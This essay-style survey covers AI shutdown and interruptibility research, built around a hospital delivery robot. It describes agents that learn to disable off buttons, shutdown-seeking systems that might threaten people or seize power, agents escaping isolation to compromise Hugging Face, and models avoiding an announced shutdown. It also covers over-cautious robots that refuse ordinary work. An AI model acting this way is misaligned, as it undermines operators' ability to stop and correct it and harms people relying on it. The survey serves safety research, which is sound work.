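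If a shutdown request is evidence of danger, as Thorstad points out, the preference can depend on the order without an infinite gap. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and the robot estimates its chance at 0.1%. A delivery worth 10 then has an expected value of about 9. If the nurse's order raises the estimate to 5%, the value drops to about −40 and the robot stops. But a robot that gives its own camera more weight than the nurse's order might raise the estimate only to 0.5%. The delivery is then worth about 5, so the robot drives on. Thorstad's agent stops only if the order raises its estimate of the danger enough, whereas a robot with a strict ranking obeys even when it is sure that the nurse is wrong.

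Strict obedience is a drawback when the nurse really is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people make mistakes about tasks but not about the stop instruction, which they consider simple enough for anybody to understand. They also require surroundings that can cope with a stop, such as a qualified pilot who takes over when somebody turns off an aircraft's autopilot. Without such surroundings, a robot that ranks obedience first will stop in front of a fire exit and block it if told to.

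### From an order to a chance of harm

An order to stop is either given or not, but danger comes in degrees. If a child runs into the corridor and nobody else is there to order a stop, the robot has only its own estimate of the risk. Designers might give that estimate lexical priority, so that the robot first minimises the chance of hurting somebody and considers its delivery only when choosing between equally safe plans.

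Such a robot would hardly ever move. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that took "do not kill" literally might refuse to drive out for a coffee. Likewise, the hospital robot would stay in its charging bay if a trip had a one-in-a-million chance of hurting somebody and staying had a one-in-ten-million chance. The value of the delivery could matter only if two plans had exactly the same estimated risk, which almost never happens.

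Asimov's clause about inaction helps a little. If a late dose of insulin has a 0.5% chance of harming a patient and the trip has a 0.01% chance of harming somebody in the corridor, the robot should go. But it would still refuse to carry printer paper, because a late delivery is less likely to harm anyone than the trip is, and most of its work is similar.

The natural fix is a cut-off below which the robot treats a risk as zero. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the robot can make deliveries again, but small risks add up, as they did with Bengio's guardrail. A step with a 0.09% chance of hurting somebody passes the test, but 1,000 independent steps like it have about a 59% chance of hurting at least one person.

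The result also depends on how engineers divide the work. A robot that assesses a trip as a whole will stop if the risk of harm is 5%, which is far above the cut-off. If it instead reassesses the danger every second of the same 100-second trip, it finds a risk of only about 0.05% each time and never stops.

Engineers could limit the total risk instead. A limit of 1% a day would allow eleven steps at 0.09% each, after which the robot would have to stop until the next day. To make the best use of that limit, it would have to save its steps for the most valuable deliveries, which again means weighing risk against reward. The cut-off for each step also trades risk against reward, but crudely, because it ignores the value of the delivery. The robot would carry printer paper past a child at a risk of 0.09% but would not deliver a useful drug at 0.11%.

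Strict priority suits an event that the robot can observe, such as an order or an alarm, much better than an estimate of danger. Benavoli and colleagues defend their focus on shutdown orders on the grounds that "shut down when told" is relatively clear and designers can plan for its consequences. With an alarm, somebody still has to decide how much danger should set it off.

### How the sign of a reward changes an agent's attitude to its end

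An agent can also rank its own shutdown first without anyone intending it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself.

The probabilities AIXI gives to what it might see next can add up to less than 100%. For example, it might give a 60% chance to a clear corridor and a 30% chance to a blocked one, which leaves 10% missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the chance of death, meaning that the agent will see nothing more and take no more actions. They prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody has written that 0 into its goals.

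Whether 0 is attractive depends on the other rewards. For a version of the agent that already knows its environment, Martin and colleagues prove that it avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. Suppose a robot's run lasts ten minutes unless it shuts itself down at the start:

| Reward per minute | Total for running | Total for shutting down | Robot's choice |
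|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +10 | 0 | Keeps running |
| −1 | −10 | 0 | Shuts down |

Subtracting 2 from every reward reversed the robot's choice. In standard reinforcement learning theory, such a shift doesn't change which policy is best, because it affects every outcome equally. Here it matters because death stays at 0 while every other reward falls by 2. If designers gave death an explicit reward and shifted that too, the choice would stay the same. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent of the same kind, whose reward is 0 at shutdown and negative everywhere else.

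An engineer could produce this effect by accident. Many designers subtract a point for each unit of time to encourage speed. Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point a minute and is twelve minutes away from a delivery worth 10. Finishing would earn −2 and shutting down now would earn 0, so the robot would try to shut itself down even if there were no child in the corridor.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. Other tripwires need an explicit rule, which a clever agent might find a way around, whereas this agent would itself aim to end its run. They add that such an agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

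The agent might also misjudge how likely it is to die. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, eventually estimates that its chance of dying on the course it actually takes is almost zero, whatever the true chance, because it only collects evidence when it survives. An agent that kept trying an unreliable off switch could therefore become too sure that the switch didn't work.

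### Shutdown as the main goal

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson develop the tripwire further in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They would give a system the single final goal of being shut down and put obstacles between it and the off button. Ideally, the system could overcome those obstacles only with an ability that people consider dangerous. For example, people worried about hacking could lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the system access in exchange for work. The system would do the work unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and press the button.

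The hospital could run its robot this way by switching it off after every twenty deliveries and keeping the button behind a door with a keypad. If the robot learned to open locked doors, it would go to the button rather than the drugs cupboard.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. For example, designers could define it as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. They could also reward the system in training every time it presses a shutdown button. Shutdown also gives a system less reason to keep making sure that it has succeeded, because it can't do anything further once it has shut down. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips, by contrast, can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting and making more.

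Goldstein and Robinson deliberately choose an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown, one of the two troublesome kinds in the theorem from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). They think training such an agent would be much easier than training the exact balance that utility indifference requires.

Training could still teach the system the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Rewarding progress towards the button carries a similar risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves, for a simple three-state environment, that an agent can get stuck at an intermediate step if its reward treats that step as even slightly valuable in itself. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for a shutdown that it can reach only once every 1,000 minutes, and engineers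 add 1 point for each minute it spends beside the button, to help it learn. Shutting down earns an average of 0.02 points a minute and waiting beside the button earns 1, so the robot waits there indefinitely.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes a system whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, with the system's capability as the pressure. A weak system can't reach its off switch, so it does the work instead, while a dangerously strong one should be able to reach the switch easily and would want to use it.

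Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the valve to work:

- Below every dangerous level of capability, there is a lower level that is already enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system reaches the switch and presses it immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous system. Conitzer calls them rather strong and uses them to show where the plan could fail. Designers would have to think of every dangerous ability in advance, and capability could suddenly jump past the level at which the valve opens.

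His ranking also runs into the problem that paralysed the cautious robot. If shutdown has strict priority, any extra chance of reaching the switch outweighs any amount of work, so the system could spend all its time trying to escape. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up after a short while clearly the best choice. Under a strict ranking, this works only if further attempts add no chance of shutdown, or add less than doing the work does. His alternative version is more likely to avoid this problem, because people promise to shut the system down once it has done a reasonable job, so doing the work also leads to shutdown.

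### Threats, drastic means and dependence

A robot whose goal is to have nurses switch it off can pursue that goal by making its twenty deliveries or by running into somebody. The nurses will certainly switch it off if it knocks a child over. The goal can therefore reward the accident that a halting reward is meant to prevent, and so can an oversized bonus for stopping.

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking systems because they expected such systems to manipulate people. A commenter on a 2023 draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI* explained why threats from such a system would be worse than threats from others. Suppose an AI system threatens to blow up a building unless people give it $100 for a staples factory. It risks being switched off, which would end its plans. If it makes the same threat in order to be shut down, people can defend themselves only by shutting it down. They can also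 be more confident that giving in will end the danger, which makes the threat more likely to work. The system might even carry out its threat at once, since real damage would be more convincing.

Another commenter replied that people should commit to shutting the system down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose that system but would be under pressure to design a better one. The draft argued that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the system would only shut down. Neither reply accounts for the damage the system does before anybody reacts. Instant compliance also makes a threat the quickest route to shutdown, so later systems with the same goal would have good reason to start with one.

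In the published version, Goldstein and Robinson consider the possibility that such a system would be either unsafe or useless. They answer that the fault would lie with the obstacles, which designers can improve because a system with this goal fails safely. One improvement would be a slow shutdown, in which people respond to bad behaviour by cutting the system's computing power until it is still running but can do almost nothing. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than working. In the draft, they also suggested a "happy" shutdown that the system wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid. But the system would then have a reason to disable the button for the sad shutdown, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

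Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only while developing AI, then deploying systems with other goals. This would remove the threats from everyday use, but they concede it would also remove the tripwire.

A system might also shut itself down by drastic means, such as blowing up the world, to use Conitzer's example. If its goal is only to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, so he suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. He would also ask for a quick shutdown with little effect on anything else, but researchers are still working out how to specify that. Goldstein and Robinson address the related worry that a system would first seize power to make sure nobody could stop its shutdown. They argue that a reasonable attempt to press the button is more likely to succeed than a fight with humanity, and that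 people who noticed the fight coming could let the system shut down. This argument is convincing if the button is within reach, but less so if people have put the button in a safe.

It may not be clear what the system has to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a system which regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to get rid of them all. In the draft's discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked whether "itself" meant one run of a language model, every copy of its weights, or a new model it had trained. Goldstein suggested that an agent with a written memory has shut down when it stops adding to that memory. Gwern answered that the agent could keep the same notes somewhere else. The question has since become more practical. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way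 to communicate, and 700 of them compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If one agent in such a group shuts itself down, the others can carry on.

A system could also build helpers that don't share its goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect the system to make them safe, because it would face the same risks from a badly designed helper that people face from the system. Gwern objected that the system has no reason to care what another system does. That seems right for anything that happens after it shuts down, but it would still have reason to care about a helper that might interfere with the shutdown.

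Even a peaceful shutdown could do harm. If a hospital relied on robots for its medicines, their sudden shutdown would be dangerous. Conitzer imagines a system that reaches its switch only after years of failing, when people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Going back to an earlier model might not help, because if a widely publicised discovery had shown the system how to reach the switch, the earlier model could use it too. He would therefore choose obstacles that a system either overcomes immediately or never overcomes.

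People would then have to decide whether to restart the system. Conitzer worries that developers would repeatedly restart it with a slightly stronger obstacle until the valve no longer opened when it should. He thinks a restart could make sense after a proper investigation, but competition might leave little time for one. The law doesn't yet give much guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it may restart.

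## Stopping the system from outside its reward

The proposals so far all change a system's rewards, preferences or beliefs so that it has its own reason to stop. A rival approach stops the system without changing any of these. Engineers fit the hospital robot with a brake it doesn't control. When a nurse presses a button or a sensor detects a child, the brake locks the wheels, however many points the delivery is worth.

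The brake is easy to fit, but if the robot is still learning, every stop lowers its score, and it may learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a stop, such as a corridor with nurses in it. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Interruptibility* (2017) that when people interrupt an agent, "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions", a property researchers call safe interruptibility.

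### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard example. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, which earns 1 because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns 0. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and neglect the more important job, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

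Orseau and Armstrong first change how a stop appears in the robot's experience. An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy with another one, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. The robot's record then shows the stop as an action of its own, and not as something that happens to anyone who goes outside. In symbols:

chance of action a = θ × I × (chance of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance of a under the robot's own policy)

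Here I is 1 in a situation that calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

The robot must also learn in a way that ignores the replaced actions. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on exactly this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target:

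- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q of any action available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the Q of the action the robot actually takes next

In a single trip with no discounting (γ = 1), walking out of the door earns 0. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Under Q-learning, the target for walking out is 1 even in the rain, because carrying a box is still the best action. Under Sarsa, the target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so the estimate settles around 0.5. Sorting indoors earns 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

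Sarsa needs only a small change. When somebody interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the changed Sarsa and ordinary Q-learning both end up choosing as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. They prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, which shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

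### The conditions on the proof

The proof requires the button to fail sometimes. If people always stop a robot in the same situation, it never learns what reward it would have earned by continuing, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, an interruption takes effect 50% of the time on the fourth visit, 90% on the hundredth and 99% on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to explore.

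A hospital would not accept a brake that works only 90% of the time. It could avoid this problem by training the robot before connecting the brake, since a robot that has stopped learning can't learn to avoid the brake. Orseau and Armstrong make this point, but they also consider the harder case of a robot that people need to interrupt while it is still adapting to a changing world.

The robot also plans badly around interruptions, as it did under exact compensation. It goes out whenever it rains, and somebody has to fetch it. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge a related gap. If people stop a robot at two every morning, it ought to put its load down beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. They think this may need a completely different solution.

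They also don't know whether every learning method is easy to adapt, and they single out policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Cullen and colleagues trained their neutral agents with PPO, which is a policy search method.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if engineers deleted every run with an alarm, the robot that sets off the alarm at a locked ward door would erase its failures from the data.

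### Letting the robot carry on in simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a button that halts the robot's body and lets an operator control it remotely. At the same time, the button feeds the robot's software input from a simulated copy of its surroundings and sends its motor commands to a simulated body. The software keeps making deliveries in the simulation and collecting reward for them, so pressing the button causes no loss of reward that could teach the software to avoid it.

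They considered rewarding the robot for being interrupted and rejected the idea. Engineers would have to find the exact amount, as with any fixed bonus, and also attach the reward to the right situations, because a learning robot credits each reward partly to the earlier situations that led to it. Hiding the button wouldn't work either. A robot that tries actions at random might lock a door, run for longer as a result, and learn to lock the door even if it has no representation of the button.

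Riedl and Harrison tested the method in a small grid. A Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked around and sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the goal, but the agent could walk to the button and disable it. The agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

| Set-up | Reward in a trial | Agent disables the button |
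|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, agent continues in simulation | 9,967 | No |

The last figure is the agent's own count, but its body spent 263 steps away from the goal, so its real work was worth only about 7,100.

The third row seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The reason is probably how the grid recorded a button press. If it records the operator's push to the left as the agent's own move, Q-learning lowers its estimate for moving left and doesn't change its estimate for staying on the goal. If it records that the agent chose to stay but ended up somewhere else, the estimate for staying falls, and going to disable the button becomes worthwhile. The guarantee therefore depends on which action the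 grid records, and an engineer could easily get this wrong.

Returning to the real world is awkward too, because the agent may be far from where its simulated body was. Riedl and Harrison let a frozen copy of the policy steer the real body back to the goal while the learning copy stays in the simulation. When they skipped this step and slightly changed the layout and rewards, the agent disabled the button every time.

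A hospital corridor full of people is much harder to simulate than a grid. If deliveries are harder in the simulation, the robot has a reason to avoid the button, and if they are easier, it has a reason to get somebody to press it. Riedl and Harrison offer no formal proof, and no guarantee for an agent that can inspect or change its own code. That excludes many of the systems people now worry about most, since frontier models write software and can sometimes tell when they are in a test.

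### A human blocker and its trained replacement

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested outside intervention on agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and saw each move before it took effect. If the move would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the monitoring for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

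Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. These were moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The guarded agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame for an agent that nobody supervised to 0.0001 for a guarded one.

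Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied, and the blocker failed in some situations the agent reached. An agent that keeps searching for reward will keep trying moves that the blocker mistakenly allows, much as a planner finds errors in a learned guardrail.

A third set of agents, the most relevant comparison for halting rewards, received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had nobody to block them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than an agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them.

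In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Once the agent had learned to keep away from the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalty. Further training on other parts of the game gradually changed the same network, until the agent drifted back down, took the penalty and learned to stay away again. The blocker couldn't forget because it was no longer learning. Like the Pong agent, a hospital robot that learns on the job could lose its caution around children after months without meeting one.

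This is decent evidence that a penalty alone is not enough for an agent that keeps learning. It is weaker evidence about blocking alone, because the blocked agents also received penalties. It also provides little evidence about a system whose training ends before people use it, because further training caused the forgetting.

A separate test in Pong is better evidence for outside stops. Saunders and colleagues used the same blocker on several other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe. A blocker can protect people even from a system whose reward encourages accidents, whereas a built-in aversion to harm would be useless if somebody got its sign wrong, as in Carey's example.

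The method needs a danger that someone can avert at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes of that kind so that the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Braking for a child is often like this, but noticing that a robot has loaded the wrong medicine is not. Events also have to unfold slowly enough for a person to step in, and the person has to watch long enough to provide examples of each kind of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing some other Atari games would take years of human time.

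### Halting AI agents in 2026

Practical guidance for AI agents has since moved towards stops that the agent can't influence. In May 2026, researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes met in Singapore. The resulting guidance defines interruptibility as people being able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should therefore give control of the stop to the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning, so that no argument the model produces for carrying on affects whether it stops.

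The guidance also favours graduated responses over a single kill switch. Operators might first slow an agent down, then pause it, cut off its access to sensitive resources, and end its run only if they have to. Whoever controls the computers the agent runs on is also responsible for undoing its effects where necessary, because stopping an agent doesn't restore, for example, hospital records it has already deleted.

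This guidance is aimed at agents that malfunction or that somebody has misused or compromised. It explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue the wrong goal, such as the robot rewarded only for deliveries.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system, already in use, that can stop models from outside their reward. The system tracks the company's research jobs, including those that train and test models, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output also stops. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system covers all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

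Many of the triggers come from other models, which examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job themselves. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a much simpler trigger. It says that training runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

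*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published later that month, lists the halt among several layers of protection, which also include training models to behave well and confining them to closed test environments.

Stopping everything when the controller fails is a sensible default for a language model in a data centre, where the usual result is lost work, but a poor one for a delivery robot, which may need power to reach a safe state.

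### Somebody has to notice

An outside stop works only if a person or a detector recognises the danger in time. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The danger was visible, but for more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked, working stop button that anyone was allowed to press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

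Perez argues that a stop is an institution as well as a device, because a society has to decide who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element in cases of informational, economic and social harm was mostly the authority to order one, while in cases involving physical harm or AI agents it was mostly the technical means. The 80% figure probably understates how effective stopping is, because an early enough stop prevents the harm and may never lead to an incident report.

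The need to stop AI agents is harder to notice because people may not know whose agents they are. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Because an owner may not know there is anything to stop, Perez would require a way to stop such a system at every point where somebody can halt it, along with emergency powers to order a stop and plans for when a stop fails.

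The brake also leaves the system's incentives unchanged. The delivery robot still loses reward each time the brake comes on, and safe interruptibility only keeps it from learning this through interruptions. A capable system might work it out from a description of the brake, and some language models have avoided a shutdown after reading that one was coming. This matters less the further the stop is from anything the system can reach. But such a stop, unlike a built-in aversion to harm, depends entirely on the person or mechanism that operates it.

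A remote operator may be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI's 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to spot the problem. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second would travel 35 metres in 35 seconds. To protect a child who runs out two metres ahead, the brake has to be on the robot, and an automatic detector has to trigger it. That detector must distinguish a child from a coat on a chair as reliably as a halting reward would have to.

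## Whether harm can be recognised without stopping too often

A robot that stops at the slightest risk delivers almost nothing, and one that stops only when danger is certain will sometimes hit people. Every proposal that relies on a system or detector to recognise danger must do much better than either. The usual complaint about cautious systems is over-triggering, which means stopping so often when there is no danger that the system becomes useless or people disable the stop.

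### What counts as harm

Before a robot can estimate whether somebody may be harmed, its designers have to decide what harm is. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that an AI system can use:

harm = the sum over y* of P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

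- a is the action the system took, x is the situation and y is what happened.
- ā is a default action, which the system could have taken instead.
- y* is an outcome that the default might have led to, and P is its probability given everything that did happen.
- U measures how good an outcome is for the person.

The "max" ensures that only losses count. If the person would have been worse off under the default, the harm is zero.

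Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, so a score that counts only survivors is the same for both. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

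A halting reward could subtract this harm from the robot's score, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the robot avoids causing it. Harm can sometimes be reduced while giving up little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also prove that for any score based only on situations, actions and outcomes, there is some change in circumstances after which the highest-scoring action does needless harm, even if engineers retrain the system. This holds as long as outcomes matter enough to the person, but the proof doesn't show how likely such a change is. Subtracting harm from the score is also demanding, because the system needs a causal model of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

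Whether there was any harm can depend on the choice of default. Suppose a patient with this disease gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor should have given treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, because half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those. If the person who did nothing was a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the formula.

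If the hospital robot's default is to stand still, which looks like the obvious choice, stopping can never count as harm, because the formula compares stopping with itself. The robot could stop while carrying a patient's insulin and record zero harm as the patient got worse. If the default is prompt delivery, the formula counts the same stop as harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when an alternative could have left them better off. They object that the default-action formula can miss obvious harm. If a doctor gives a patient the standard drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the formula finds no harm, because giving that drug is the natural default. Richens and colleagues reply that the question in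 this case is whether the drug itself caused harm, so the right comparison is with no treatment. They also object that the well-being definition counts too many people as harming others. For example, they argue that Alice would count as harming Bob if she didn't give him her golf club, unaware that it would have scared off a robber.

The choice of default matters when stopping would also harm people. It matters little when a robot is about to hit a child, because any sensible default would make the robot stop.

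### When a stop is worth making

Let p be the probability that driving on will hurt somebody, H the size of the harm in points, and C the value the robot gives up by stopping. Driving on loses p × H on average and stopping loses C. The robot should therefore stop when:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If a delivery robot loses 10,000 points for hurting somebody and misses out on 10 points by shutting down before it delivers, it should stop whenever the chance of hurting somebody is above 0.1%.

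Now suppose there is real danger on 1 trip in 10,000. The robot's detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it sounds an alarm on 99% of dangerous trips, and it gives a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Over a million trips, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

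Although the detector is right 99% of the time, about 99% of the stops are false because safe trips are so much more common than dangerous ones. The robot should still stop at every alarm. The chance of danger after an alarm is 99 in 10,098, or 0.98%, almost ten times the threshold. Driving on would lose 98 points on average, compared with 10 for stopping.

Over the million trips, a robot that never stopped would lose 1,000,000 points through injuries. One that obeyed the detector would lose 110,980, with 100,980 from its stops and 10,000 from the danger it missed. One that stopped on every trip would lose 10,000,000. A detector can therefore be worth obeying even when a high proportion of the stops it causes are false. However, if the false alarm rate rose above about 9.9%, the chance of danger after an alarm would fall below 0.1%, and the robot would lose fewer points by ignoring the detector.

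Engineers can also make a detector less sensitive. Suppose it then catches only 90% of the dangers but gives false alarms on just 0.1% of safe trips. The total loss is about 110,900 points, nearly the same as before, with a tenth of the false stops and nine more injuries. If an injury counts for 100,000 points instead of 10,000, the total loss is about 201,000 with the more sensitive setting and about 1,011,000 with the less sensitive one. So people who disagree about whether a robot stops too often may be disagreeing about how many lost deliveries are as bad as one injury.

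This calculation doesn't account for how the nurses would react to false stops. At 100 trips a day, they would see a false stop almost every day and a real one three or four times a year. If they grew tired of this and switched the detector off, the robot would go back to losing 1,000,000 points per million trips. A less sensitive detector is therefore safer if it stops the robot rarely enough that the nurses leave it on.

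The rule also depends on a reasonably accurate p. A guardrail that uses the highest plausible estimate of danger will stop more often than it should under the rule. Risks below the threshold still add up over many trips.

### When stopping itself hurts someone

A stop can delay a medicine or block a way out. Let q be the probability that stopping hurts somebody and K the size of that harm. The robot should now stop only when:

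p × H > C + q × K

Suppose the same alarm sounds on three trips, so that p is 0.98% each time, and that H and K are both 10,000.

| Cargo | Expected loss from stopping | Stop if p is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | 10 | 0.1% | Stop |
| Insulin, 0.5% chance that a delay harms the patient | 60 | 0.6% | Stop |
| Insulin, 1% chance that a delay harms the patient | 110 | 1.1% | Don't stop |

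A robot that knows nothing about its cargo can't make this distinction. Nor can a robot that receives a fixed bonus for stopping.

Where the robot stops also matters. Blocking a fire exit for two minutes is harmless on an ordinary day. But suppose the fire alarm has just gone off, there is a 1% chance that the fire is real, and stopping would trap 20 people. At a harm of 10,000 per person, the expected harm of stopping is 0.01 × 20 × 10,000 = 2,000. The robot should therefore keep moving until it is clear of the exit, unless the chance of hitting somebody is above about 20%.

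Sometimes a system can't avoid hurting someone. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane, eight seconds ahead. Its designers allow ten seconds for a driver to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, its driver, and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him much more severely. By their definition, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because its only other option was worse. Bob objects that it could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, and the designers should have counted an alert among the car's options, steering into the fence did strictly harm him.

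Judging whether the system was right to stop requires a list of everything else it could have done. A halting reward works better if it compares all the possible actions, as LeCun's planner does, than if it rewards doing nothing.

### Letting language-model agents quit

A language model working in somebody's email or bank account rarely has figures for p, H and C. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried something simpler and told such agents that they could quit. They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in ToolEmu, an environment where one language model imitates the software tools another uses. The requests were innocent but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

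Each agent worked under three sets of instructions. The standard set didn't mention quitting. Another allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The strictest required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences for any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with standard instructions sent the money to the first address. The agent that was allowed to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The agent with the strictest instructions stopped and asked which address to use.

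Across the 12 models, the strictest instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that clear instructions can overcome. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, standard to strictest | Helpfulness, standard to strictest |
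|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 to 2.22 | 1.05 to 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 to 1.87 | 1.16 to 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 to 2.11 | 1.96 to 1.91 |
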